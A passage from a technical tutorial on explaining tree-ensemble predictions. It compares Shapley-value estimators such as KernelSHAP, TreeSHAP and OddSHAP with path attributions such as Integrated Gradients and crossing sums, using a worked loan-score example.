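The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these four axioms. The attributions add up to the full difference (efficiency, the game-theoretic name for completeness). Features that make the same contribution to every set get equal credit (symmetry). A feature that never changes the output gets no credit (dummy). The attributions of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions (linearity). Linearity lets us attribute each tree of an ensemble separately and add the results. In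 the loan model, the first tree accounts for the 2.5 and the 1.5, and the second accounts for the 1. The third contributes nothing because both debt ratios are above 5.

An exact calculation needs the value of each of the $2^d$ sets. With a single reference input, this takes 1,024 queries for 10 features and over a million for 20.

### KernelSHAP: Shapley values from a regression

KernelSHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee (2017), avoids this cost by turning the calculation into a regression, which one can then solve approximately from a sample of sets. Each data point is a hybrid input. Its predictors are $d$ zeros and ones that record which features have switched, and its target is the model's output. In the notation of Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, the regression is

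$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{0 < |S| < d} \mu(S) \Big( v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset),$$

with the kernel

$$\mu(S) = \binom{d-2}{|S|-1}^{-1}.$$

(Lundberg and Lee's original kernel, $(d-1) / \big[\binom{d}{|S|}|S|(d-|S|)\big]$, differs only by a constant factor, which does not affect the solution.)

To see why the solution gives the Shapley values, set the derivative of the constrained problem to zero for two features $i$ and $j$ and subtract one equation from the other. Most terms cancel, leaving

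$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{1}{d-1} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \binom{d-2}{|T|}^{-1} \big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\big].$$

Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives the same expression. The regression therefore reproduces every difference between two Shapley values, and the constraint fixes the sum of all the values. In the loan model, the Shapley value for income minus the one for debt ratio is $\frac{1}{2}[(1-0) + (2-1)] = 1$, and the value for debt ratio minus the one for years is $\frac{1}{2}[(0-1) + (4-2)] = 0.5$. The only three numbers with these differences and a sum of 5 are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.

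LIME can fit the same linear model to the same hybrid inputs, but it gives less weight to hybrids farther from the explained input. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to hybrids in which almost no features or almost all of them have switched. With ten features, a hybrid with one or nine switched gets 70 times the weight of a hybrid with five switched. The choice of weights can change the attributions even with three features. If LIME's weights fall so steeply that only the approved applicant and the hybrids that differ from her in one feature count, the fit returns 4 for income, 3 for the debt ratio and 1 for years. These are the drops in score when each feature alone switches back, and they add up to 8 instead of 5.

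Such disagreements are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Choosing which sets to evaluate

With more than about 15 features, one usually evaluates only some of the sets, and the choice of sets affects the error. *Permutation sampling* draws a random order, switches the features one by one in that order and records each change in the model's output. With the order income, debt ratio, years, the contributions are 1, 3 and 1. The contributions from each order satisfy completeness, and their average over many orders approaches the Shapley values. However, each evaluation helps to estimate at most two features' values.

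KernelSHAP uses every evaluation for all features at once. The original version samples sets in proportion to the kernel, so with ten features, 39% of its draws are sets of one or nine. *Leverage-score sampling* draws each set in proportion to how strongly its data point can influence the fitted coefficients. Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter showed in 2025 that, for this regression, this amounts to choosing a set size uniformly and then a random set of that size. Sets of one or nine then make up 22% of the draws, which leaves more draws for the middle sizes, where most sets are. KernelSHAP with this sampling is called Leverage SHAP.

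*Paired sampling* also evaluates the complement of every sampled set. Permutation sampling can do the equivalent by following each order with its reverse. The order above gave 1 for income, 3 for the debt ratio and 1 for years, and its reverse gives 4, 0 and 1. Averaging the two orders gives 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which are the exact Shapley values.

This is not a coincidence. If features interact at most in pairs, then

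$$\phi_i = \frac{v(N) - v(\emptyset)}{2} + \frac{v(\{i\}) - v(N \setminus \{i\})}{2},$$

so a single set and its complement are enough to find one Shapley value. For 20 features, 40 evaluations give all the Shapley values exactly, instead of more than a million.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a general reason why pairing helps. Every value function is the sum of two parts:

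$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(N \setminus S)}{2}.$$

Exchanging the explained input and the reference flips the sign of every Shapley value. The exchange leaves the even part unchanged, so the even part's Shapley values equal their own negatives and must be zero. The attributions therefore depend only on the odd part. With paired samples, the regression separates into one fit for the odd part and one for the even part, so errors in fitting the even part cannot affect the attributions. But pairing isn't guaranteed to help, because a fixed number of samples then covers only half as many independent sets.

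### Surrogates for the value function

KernelSHAP approximates the value function $v$ with a linear function, but a more flexible surrogate may fit $v$ better from the same evaluations. Because the surrogate approximates $v$, which takes sets of features as inputs, it doesn't have to resemble the model. It can be any type of function whose Shapley values are easy to compute.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit boosted trees and then correct for what the trees get wrong. Their method, Regression MSR, relies on linearity: the Shapley value of $v$ is that of the surrogate $g$ plus that of the remainder $v - g$. It computes the first term exactly and estimates the second by sampling:

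$$\tilde\phi_i = \phi_i(g) + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \big[v(S_k) - g(S_k)\big]\, c_i(S_k).$$

The coefficient $c_i(S)$ is positive if $S$ contains $i$ and negative otherwise. Its size is the Shapley weight divided by the probability of drawing $S$.

Without a surrogate, this method is called maximum sample reuse (MSR). It uses each evaluation for every feature, but its variance depends on the size of $v$ itself. MSR would be very noisy for credit scores around 600 that differ by a few points. With a good surrogate, the variance depends only on the residuals, which are much smaller.

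The correction matters because, if trees cannot represent the value function well, a tree surrogate alone can be biased no matter how many sets are evaluated. But some bias remains if the same evaluations are used for both fitting and correcting. The trees have already shrunk the residuals on those sets, so the correction is too small and the estimate stays too close to the surrogate's Shapley values. Cross-fitting makes the estimates unbiased by dividing the evaluations into ten parts, fitting the surrogate on nine, correcting it on the tenth, and averaging over all ten choices. Without cross-fitting, the tree version typically had 1.8 times the error but ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster.

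Witter and colleagues measured squared error relative to the size of the true Shapley values on eight datasets, using 40 queries per feature. The average error was 0.148% for permutation sampling, 0.088% for KernelSHAP, 0.046% for Leverage SHAP and 0.014% for the cross-fitted tree version of Regression MSR.

PolySHAP replaces the linear function with a polynomial that includes products of features. For the loan model, with 1 for a switched feature and 0 for an unswitched one, the polynomial is

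$$v = \text{income} + \text{years} + 3 \cdot \text{income} \cdot \text{debt ratio}.$$

The features in a product share its coefficient equally, so income gets $1 + 3/2 = 2.5$ and the debt ratio gets $3/2 = 1.5$. Unlike an uncorrected tree surrogate, this fit yields the exact Shapley values once it includes all sets, even if the polynomial leaves out important interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues also proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling returns the same estimates as PolySHAP with all products of two features. PolySHAP can therefore improve on paired KernelSHAP only if it includes products of three or more features, and for 101 features a full third-order polynomial has over 170,000 terms.

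The odd estimator, OddSHAP, reduces this number by including only terms that belong to the odd part of $v$ and using boosted trees to pick the most important ones. It then fits the chosen terms by regression. The trees affect only which terms enter the regression, so a poor tree model reduces accuracy without creating a permanent bias. If the budget is below ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP instead returns the tree surrogate's Shapley values without a correction.

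Fumagalli and colleagues compared these estimators at about 100 set evaluations per feature. The table divides each estimator's mean squared error by that of Leverage SHAP, so values below 1 mean lower error than Leverage SHAP.

| Estimator | Film reviews (14 features) | House prices (15) | Images (16) | Breast cancer (30) | Health survey (79) | Crime rates (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 16 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
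| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PolySHAP, up to three features | 1.0 | 0.001 | 1.1 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Boosted trees, uncorrected | 4.7 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 13 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Regression MSR | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 9.4 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Correcting the trees lowered the error on all six datasets, and by a factor of more than ten on the film reviews. On the breast cancer data, Regression MSR was still nine times worse than Leverage SHAP, whereas Witter and colleagues had found that it had a third of Leverage SHAP's error on breast cancer data. The two benchmarks explained different models with different references, so rankings on a single dataset evidently do not generalise well. For the four tabular datasets here, the explained models are also boosted trees, which probably favours tree surrogates. Fumagalli and colleagues point out the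 same advantage for Regression MSR in the PolySHAP experiments.

A stronger assumption can reduce the error further when it holds. The comparison behind the table also includes a fractional factorial design, a fixed plan of evaluations that treats all interactions of five or more features as zero. Its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on the breast cancer data but 35 times OddSHAP's on the film reviews, where the explained model was a neural network.

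A single set evaluation can take many queries. For the four tabular datasets, each evaluation averaged over 50 reference cases, so the 11,126 evaluations for one prediction in the crime data would take about 556,000 queries through an interface. Using a few well-chosen references may save more queries than switching to a better estimator.

### Choosing evaluations adaptively

All the sampling schemes above treat feature sets of the same size alike. If only 5 of 60 features matter, they still use most of their model evaluations to vary the other 55. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each set based on the model's outputs for earlier sets.

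Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, a model that gives both an estimate and an uncertainty for every set. The estimates rely on similarity between sets. For two sets $S$ and $S'$, the assumed covariance is

$$k(S, S') = \sigma^2 \prod_{j \,\in\, S \,\triangle\, S'} \beta_j,$$

where the product runs over the features that are in one set but not the other, and each $\beta_j$ lies between 0 and 1. A feature that hardly affects the output gets a $\beta_j$ near 1, so an answer for one set also says a lot about the set that differs only in that feature. Because Shapley values are linear in $v$, the uncertainty about all the sets translates directly into uncertainty about the Shapley values. The algorithm evaluates the set that it expects to reduce this uncertainty most, updates the $\beta_j$ and repeats.

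On 15 tasks with at most 512 evaluations, ShaplEIG was the most accurate method overall, and only Regression MSR sometimes came close. The same Gaussian process surrogate often did much worse with random sets, so ShaplEIG's advantage does not come from the surrogate alone. Picking the set with the most uncertain value was often worse than picking at random, since an uncertain value may have little effect on the Shapley values.

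ShaplEIG is slow: a single run with 2,048 evaluations can take up to 23 hours, according to *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026). Their faster version models only the odd part of the value function, evaluates sets in pairs, and refits the $\beta_j$ only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. It was 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG at about the same accuracy. For the crime data, computing time, excluding the evaluations, fell from 18 hours to less than a minute.

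ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it needed up to half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Whether this saves time depends on how long each evaluation takes. At 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner, but at 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every competitor for the same total time. Many models behind a remote interface are this slow, and each query may also cost money. On some tasks with 20 or fewer features, other estimators were more accurate, and Rundel and colleagues do not know which property of the tasks is responsible.

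A Gaussian process can also bias the estimate. It reproduces every observed value, so the Shapley values are exact once it has observed all $2^d$ sets. Before that, its predictions for unevaluated sets and its reported uncertainty both depend on the assumed covariance. If that covariance is a poor match for the value function, the estimate can be wrong and the reported uncertainty too small. Permutation sampling and cross-fitted Regression MSR are better choices when the estimates must be unbiased.

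### Exact values from readable trees

TreeSHAP, a family of algorithms by Lundberg and colleagues, uses the splits and leaf values of a tree ensemble to compute exact Shapley values without sampling. Because Shapley values are linear in the model, it can treat each tree, and even each leaf, separately.

Consider the *interventional* version first, which replaces absent features with the values of a reference input. For a given leaf, sort the features on the path from the root into two groups. Group $A$ contains those for which only the explained input meets the leaf's conditions, and group $B$ those for which only the reference does. A hybrid input reaches the leaf exactly when it takes all of $A$ from the explained input and all of $B$ from the reference. If neither input meets the conditions on some feature, no hybrid reaches the leaf, and a feature for which both meet them plays no role.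 With $a$ features in $A$, $b$ features in $B$ and leaf value $\ell$, the leaf contributes

$$\ell\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} \;\text{ to each feature in } A, \qquad -\ell\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!} \;\text{ to each feature in } B.$$

The fractions are the shares of orders in which switching that feature makes the hybrid input enter or leave the leaf.

In the first tree of the loan model, the approved applicant is the explained input and the refused one is the reference. The leaf worth 4 requires an income of at least 50 and a debt ratio below 30. The approved applicant meets both conditions and the refused one meets neither, so each feature gets $4 \cdot 1/2 = 2$. The leaf worth 1 requires the same income but a debt ratio of at least 30, a condition only the refused applicant meets. This leaf adds 0.5 to income and subtracts 0.5 from the debt ratio. The totals are 2.5 for income and 1.5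 for the debt ratio, as before.

A program finds the groups by walking down each tree from the root. If both inputs go the same way at a split, it follows that branch. If they go different ways, it follows both branches, adding the feature to $A$ on one and to $B$ on the other. If the feature is already in one of these groups, it follows only the branch taken by the input which that group implies. The running time is at most proportional to $T L R$, for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves each and $R$ reference inputs.

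The *path-dependent* version needs no reference inputs. It uses the number of training cases that passed through each node, which many tree libraries store with the model. The value of a set $S$ at a node $n$ follows from a recursion:

$$G(n) = \begin{cases} \text{leaf value} & \text{if } n \text{ is a leaf,} \\ G(\text{child that } x \text{ enters}) & \text{if the split feature is in } S, \\ r_{\text{left}}\, G(\text{left}) + r_{\text{right}}\, G(\text{right}) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

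where $r_{\text{left}}$ and $r_{\text{right}}$ are the shares of the node's training cases that went each way.

Running this recursion separately for every set would again take exponential time, so TreeSHAP runs it for all sets at once. A Shapley weight depends only on the size of a set, so the algorithm needs only the combined weight of the sets of each size that reach a node. It carries a list of these combined weights down the tree and extends it whenever the path splits on a new feature. At a leaf, it removes one feature at a time from the list to obtain that feature's contribution. Each removal takes up to $D$ steps for a path of length $D$, and there are up to $D$ features to remove, so the total running time is $O(T L D^2)$. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and depth 6, this takes on the order of a million elementary steps per prediction and requires no model queries.

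### Product games and QuadraSHAP

The formula for a single leaf is a special case of a *product game*, in which the value of a set is a product with one factor per feature. QuadraSHAP, by Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, computes Shapley values for all such games. If a present feature contributes the factor $u_j$ and an absent one contributes 1, then

$$\phi_i = (u_i - 1) \int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - t + t u_j)\, dt.$$

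If each other feature is included independently with probability $t$, the expected factor for feature $j$ is $1 - t + t u_j$. Because the inclusions are independent, the expected product equals the product of the expected factors. The integral averages this product over $t$ from 0 to 1, which gives every set size the weight that the Shapley formula requires.

The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most $d - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical integration method, computes its integral exactly from its values at $\lceil d/2 \rceil$ points. For the leaf with value 4 in the loan model, the factors are 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one. One point, $t = 0.5$, is enough and gives each feature $4 \cdot 0.5 = 2$.

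Fewer points often suffice. Mohammadi and colleagues derive an error bound that users can compute from the factors beforehand to find how many points guarantee a chosen tolerance. On a survival analysis problem with 396,065 features, the exact calculation took about five minutes per explanation on a graphics processor, compared with an average of 0.36 seconds at a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The guarantee covers only the numerical integration, not rounding errors or the error from using a limited sample of reference cases.

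The method also applies to models other than trees if their output is a product or a sum of products. One example is the Cox model, a common survival model in which risk is the exponential of a weighted sum. The logarithm of that risk is the weighted sum itself, so explaining the logarithm requires no integration.

### Exact for one value function only

An exact Shapley value has no sampling error, but it still depends on the chosen value function. The two versions of TreeSHAP, for example, can give different exact values for the same prediction.

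Suppose that 100 applicants were used to train the first tree of the loan model. Of the 50 with an income of at least 50, 40 have a debt ratio below 30. Of the other 50, only 10 do. The average output of the tree is 1.7, and its output for the approved applicant is 4, so there are 2.3 points to divide. The tree splits on income first, but an equivalent tree could split on the debt ratio first and give the same output for every possible applicant. The table shows the exact Shapley values under each value function. (For the conditional one, we match applicants only on which side of each threshold they fall.)

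| Value function | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional (marginal draws) | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Conditional | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Path-dependent, income split first | 1.85 | 0.45 |
| Path-dependent, debt ratio split first | 0.80 | 1.50 |

The first two rows differ because income and the debt ratio are correlated. The last two differ because of the order of the splits, even though the data and the model's outputs are identical. When the tree splits on income first, the path-dependent version estimates a missing debt ratio only from applicants on the same side of the income threshold, as conditional draws would, but estimates a missing income from all applicants, as marginal draws would. When the tree splits on the debt ratio first, the two features swap treatment.

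The path-dependent version is convenient when no reference data are available, but its attributions depend partly on an arbitrary detail of how the tree was built. The interventional version's attributions depend only on the model's outputs and the reference data, so an outsider could check them by querying the model. Anyone who publishes TreeSHAP values should state which version they used and identify any reference data.

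## Attribution along a path through a model that jumps

Shapley values switch features one at a time, so they rely on hybrid inputs. A *path attribution* moves all the features together, from the reference input to the explained input, and adds up the model's changes along the way. The best-known version, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients. In a tree ensemble those gradients are zero, but the output still jumps at each *crossing*, a point where the path passes a boundary between different output values. Adding up these jumps gives an exact attribution.

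### Integrated Gradients and its axioms

Integrated Gradients uses the straight path $x(t) = x' + t(x - x')$, which leads from the reference $x'$ at $t = 0$ to the explained input $x$ at $t = 1$. The attribution of feature $j$ is

$$a_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x(t)\big)\, dt .$$

The integral is the average slope in feature $j$ along the path, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels. In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the approximation within 5% of the true value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

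They justify the method with axioms. Completeness, dummy and linearity are the same as for the Shapley value. The other two are:

- Sensitivity: if the two inputs differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. (This follows from completeness.)
- Implementation invariance: two models that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently they are built. Path-dependent TreeSHAP fails this one.

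Any other path that moves steadily from $x'$ to $x$ also satisfies these axioms, and so does an average over several such paths. In *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) point out that the Shapley value with a single reference input is such an average. It averages over $d!$ axis-parallel paths, one for each order in which the features can change.

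The straight line is the only single path that guarantees symmetry. If a model treats two features interchangeably, and the features equal each other in each of the two inputs, they get equal attributions. On any other path, one feature is ahead of the other for some stretch. One can then construct a symmetric model whose output changes only on that stretch, as the product of the two features' progress. The slope in each feature is the progress of the other, so the feature that is behind gets more credit. The same effect explains why the straight path and the Shapley value can disagree about the loan model.

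### Why numerical integration fails on trees

The proof of completeness requires $f$ to be continuous everywhere, but a tree's output is discontinuous. Every attribution is zero with exact derivatives, and finite differences are little better.

Suppose we place ten evenly spaced points on the path from the refused loan applicant (income 40, debt ratio 40, 1 year in the job) to the approved one (60, 25, 5), so that income rises by 2 from each point to the next. We estimate the slope at each point by raising income by 0.5. The estimate is zero unless the point lies within 0.5 below the income threshold of 50, where the score rises by 1. If a point does lie there, its estimated slope is $1/0.5 = 2$, and numerical integration multiplies this by the interval of 2, which attributes 4 to income. Income therefore gets either 0 or 4, depending on where the points fall, rather than the actual rise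 of 1.

Hentschel's working paper *TreeIG* (2026) measured the size of these errors. For a single tree with one feature, five thresholds and a true change of 1, numerical integration gave 0 with 5 points, 1.155 with 20 or 100 points, and 1.008 with 1,000. Hentschel then trained boosted trees to predict house prices in Ames, Iowa, from 292 features, and compared the sum of the attributions for each of 100 houses with the actual change in the prediction. The errors below are multiples of the actual change.

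| Points on the path | Median error | 95th percentile | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 8.46 | 45.09 |
| 200 | 4.45 | 22.66 | 73.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 6.34 | 12.43 |

An error of exactly 1 results when every attribution is zero, so with 20 points the method probably missed all the jumps for many of the houses. With 200 points it presumably caught more jumps but gave each one far too much weight.

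### The crossing sum

The correct value follows from replacing each jump with a steep ramp. Suppose that the output jumps from $a$ to $b$ when feature $j$ rises past a threshold. Let the output rise evenly over an interval of width $\varepsilon$ instead. The slope on the ramp is $(b-a)/\varepsilon$, and the path spends a share $\varepsilon/(x_j - x'_j)$ of its length there. The contribution to the integral is

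$$(x_j - x'_j) \cdot \frac{b-a}{\varepsilon} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{x_j - x'_j} = b - a .$$

The width cancels, so the result stays the same as the ramp becomes a jump. All the credit goes to feature $j$, because the ramp is flat in every other direction. (Mathematicians describe the limit as a Dirac impulse, a derivative that is zero except at one point but still has a finite integral.)

If the path has crossings at times $t_1, \dots, t_Q$, and the crossing at $t_q$ belongs to feature $j_q$, the attribution of feature $j$ is the *crossing sum*

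$$a_j = \sum_{q:\, j_q = j} \Big[ f\big(x(t_q^+)\big) - f\big(x(t_q^-)\big) \Big],$$

where $t_q^-$ and $t_q^+$ are the moments just before and just after the crossing. Completeness holds because the output after each crossing is the output before the next.

The path from the refused to the approved applicant has three crossings.

| Time | Income, debt ratio, years | Feature that crosses | Score before | Score after | Jump |
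|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45, 36.25, 2 | Years | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 50, 32.5, 3 | Income | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 53.3, 30, 3.7 | Debt ratio | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The attributions are 1 for income, 3 for the debt ratio and 1 for years. Explaining the refused applicant relative to the approved one reverses the path, which changes only their signs.

### Why the debt ratio now ranks first

The Shapley values for the same two applicants are 2.5 for income, 1.5 for the debt ratio and 1 for years, so the two methods rank different features first. They differ because of 3 points that the first tree adds only if income and the debt ratio both pass their thresholds. The Shapley values split these points equally between the two features, while the crossing sum gives them all to the feature that crosses last. On this path the debt ratio crosses last, because its threshold lies two thirds of the way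 between the two applicants and the income threshold lies halfway.

This also happens in continuous models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a reference of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Along the straight path between them, $x_1$ is always smaller, so it gets the whole change of 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature 0.5. They say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

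There is a case for crediting the condition that is met last, since when two conditions must both hold, that one is holding the applicant back. But which condition comes last can depend on details that hardly seem relevant. The next table varies the approved applicant's debt ratio. All three versions of her score 5 points and have the same Shapley values.

| Approved applicant's debt ratio | Crosses last | Income | Debt ratio | Years |
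|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Debt ratio | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | Both at once | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 15 | Income | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(The row for 20 uses a rule for simultaneous crossings that comes up below.)

The scale of a feature matters too. Ward and colleagues note that a non-linear transformation of a feature leaves Shapley values unchanged but bends the path, which changes the path attribution. Suppose the approved applicant's debt ratio is 22. It crosses at $t = 0.56$, after income, and gets 3 points. If the model instead takes the logarithm of the debt ratio as input, with its thresholds converted to match, the crossing moves to $t = 0.48$. Income now crosses last and gets 4 points, while the debt ratio gets none. Both models make the same decision about every applicant. A data scientist who uses trees has little reason to care whether a feature is on a logarithmic scale, so this seems a serious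 drawback for tree models.

Averaging over many references reduces both problems. If the approved applicants' debt ratios are spread evenly between 10 and 30, income gets 1 point in half of the comparisons and 4 in the other half. The averages are 2.5 for income and 1.5 for the debt ratio, which equal the Shapley values. This match depends on the even spread, but Ward and colleagues observe that averages over references often come close to Shapley values.

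They also show that the two methods agree exactly, even with one reference, for models that are sums of single-feature functions and products of two features. In a product such as $x_1 x_2$, the effect of one feature grows linearly with the other, so the straight path averages it the same way the two orders do, unlike in a tree, where the whole effect of the interaction occurs at one point on the path.

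Ward and colleagues prefer the straight line because it almost always passes closer to the training data than paths parallel to the axes. They report that Shapley values can be less consistent than attributions from the straight path in experiments with different amounts of missing data, and they blame paths that run through regions with little training data. The loan path supports them to some extent, because an applicant with income 50, debt ratio 32.5 and 3 years in the job is quite ordinary. But points between two real cases are not always realistic, and a shorter path, such as one that ends at a nearby counterfactual, reduces that risk.

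### Models that mix smooth and stepped parts

Merrill and colleagues used the crossing sum in 2019 as one part of Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG). Their method covers models of the form $f(x) = g(x, D(x))$, where $g$ is smooth and $D$ is a set of stepped functions such as trees. It works as follows:

1. List every time at which the path meets a boundary of $D$.
2. Between those times, integrate the gradient as usual.
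3. At each of those times, give the jump to the feature that crosses.
4. Add up the contributions for each feature.

Methods that handle trees and networks separately have trouble with such models, because a non-linear step at the end combines the parts' outputs. Suppose a lender adds a tenth of a point to the loan score for every thousand of income above 40 thousand, then squares the total. The squaring stands in for the curved function that converts scores to ranks. The squared total is 0 for the refused applicant and 49 for the approved one.

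| Part of the path | Total before | Total after | Rise in squared total | Credit goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40 to 45 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Income |
| Years reach 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Years |
| Income 45 to 50 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 | Income |
| Income reaches 50 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Income |
| Income 50 to 53.3 | 3 | 3.33 | 2.11 | Income |
| Debt ratio falls below 30 | 3.33 | 6.33 | 29 | Debt ratio |
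| Income 53.3 to 60 | 6.33 | 7 | 8.89 | Income |

Income gets 18, the debt ratio 29 and years 2. Before squaring, income and the debt ratio would each have got 3 of the 7 points. The debt ratio now gets more than income because its jump comes late in the path, where the squared total rises steeply.

Merrill and colleagues found a similar but smaller shift in a network that classifies forest cover from terrain data. When they converted its output to ranks, the four most important features stayed in the same order, but the vertical distance to water rose from ninth to fifth.

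If $k$ features cross at the same moment, there is no single feature to credit. GIG then applies the Shapley formula to the corner where the boundaries meet:

$$\zeta_i = \sum_{S \subseteq K \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k - |S| - 1)!}{k!}\, \big[ f_{S \cup \{i\}} - f_S \big].$$

Here $K$ is the set of features that cross, and $f_S$ is the output right beside the corner, on the side where the features in $S$ have passed their thresholds and the others have not. In the row of the earlier table where the approved applicant's debt ratio is 20, the first tree's four outputs around the corner are 0, 1, 0 and 4. Income gets $(1 + 4)/2 = 2.5$ and the debt ratio gets $(0 + 3)/2 = 1.5$.

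A corner requires up to $2^k$ evaluations. Merrill and colleagues saw at most a few corners per thousand crossings in their studies, but corners may be much more common when comparing two real cases with many yes-or-no features. If a tree program sets the threshold for each of these features at 0.5, all those that differ between the two cases cross at exactly $t = 0.5$. In a tree model with only yes-or-no features, GIG then returns the ordinary Shapley values.

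It also has their problem with impossible inputs. The earlier model with a job and a payslip returns 1 for anyone with a job, 0 for someone with neither, and 5 for the impossible applicant who has a payslip but no job. The straight path from "neither" to "both" runs into the corner, where the formula uses the output for that applicant, so the job gets an attribution of −1.5 and the payslip gets 2.5.

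### What the uniqueness claim covers

Merrill and colleagues prove that GIG is the only method that satisfies an extended list of axioms for models of this kind. Four of the axioms are additions:

- Strong symmetry: if swapping two features turns one model into another, the attributions swap as well, provided that the model is continuous along the path.
- Insensitivity to remote change: the attributions depend only on the model's outputs in the immediate surroundings of the path.
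- Insensitivity to constant variables: a feature with the same value in both inputs gets zero.
- Reflexivity: exchanging the two inputs flips the sign of every attribution.

Merrill and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that GIG's attributions are objective and Shapley values subjective because Shapley values require a choice of what to do with absent features. Their axiom of insensitivity to remote change rules out Shapley values, which use hybrid inputs far from the path. Someone who thinks the score of an applicant with income 60 and a debt ratio of 40 is relevant to the explanation has no reason to accept that axiom. GIG also leaves the choice of reference and the scale of each feature to the user, and both can change the attributions. Ward and two co-authors, who had all worked on GIG, wrote a year later that the claim to uniqueness is irrelevant for most applications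 and that the choice of path is what matters.

The proof covers only boundaries perpendicular to an axis, like those of ordinary trees. A rule such as "income must exceed the debt ratio by at least 20" has a slanted boundary. If the ramp is flat along that boundary, the ramp argument still gives a plausible split, in which each feature gets credit in proportion to how much it moves the applicant towards the other side. Between our two applicants, income adds 20 to the difference and the debt ratio adds 15, so a jump of 1 splits into 0.57 and 0.43. Merrill and colleagues describe this extension for paths that meet one boundary at a time, but their theorem does not show that it is the only reasonable split. Nearest-neighbour rules typically have slanted or curved boundaries, as do smooth classifiers that return only a label.

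### Finding the crossings in a readable tree

Ward and colleagues published an algorithm that finds the crossings by passing a segment of the path down a tree. If both ends of the segment go the same way at a split, the algorithm continues with the whole segment. Otherwise it cuts the segment at the threshold and follows both parts, so it visits only the branches that the path enters. In the first tree of the loan model, the split on income cuts the path at $t = 0.5$. The earlier part ends in the leaf with value 0. The later part reaches the split on the debt ratio, which cuts it at $t = 0.67$, and the two pieces end in the leaves with values 1 and 4.

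TreeIG, Hentschel's method, starts from the list of splits instead. For a split on feature $j$ with threshold $c$, the only possible crossing time is

$$t = \frac{c - x'_j}{x_j - x'_j}.$$

TreeIG discards the split if $t$ lies outside the range from 0 to 1, or if the path is in a different branch of the tree at that point. In the loan model, the third tree's threshold of 5 gives $t = 2.33$, which is beyond the approved applicant. For each remaining split, TreeIG compares the prediction just before the crossing with the prediction just after. It needs no queries or tuning. An open-source package supports scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM.

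On the Ames data, the attributions added up to the change in prediction for every house, apart from rounding errors. This checks only the program, since any correct crossing sum is complete. In a simulation, Hentschel fitted boosted trees of increasing size to a known smooth function of two features, $\sin(x_1) + \frac{1}{2}x_2^2 + \frac{3}{4}x_1x_2$, and compared the crossing sums with the exact Integrated Gradients of that function. With 5 trees of depth 1, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70 for the two features, and an average path had 1.3 crossings. With 200 trees of depth 4, both correlations were 0.99 and the average path had 140 crossings. The crossing sum therefore approaches Integrated Gradients as the trees approach a smooth function, at least with two independent features.

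It is unclear how much faster the method is than numerical integration. Hentschel's table lists 0.0082 seconds for all 2,930 houses and 2,764 seconds for numerical integration with 1,000 points on 100 of them, a ratio of about 337,000, but his text gives a ratio of roughly 2,700. The discrepancy matters little in practice because numerical integration was too inaccurate to use. TreeSHAP took 0.033 seconds and, averaged over all houses, ranked the features almost identically to the method. But averages can hide disagreements about single predictions, such as the reversed order in the loan model.

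### Forests that average probabilities

Hentschel excludes classifiers, such as random forests, that average the probabilities or votes of their trees. Boosted classifiers add up their trees' outputs on the logit scale before converting the sum to a probability, and he argues that a forest has no such additive score.

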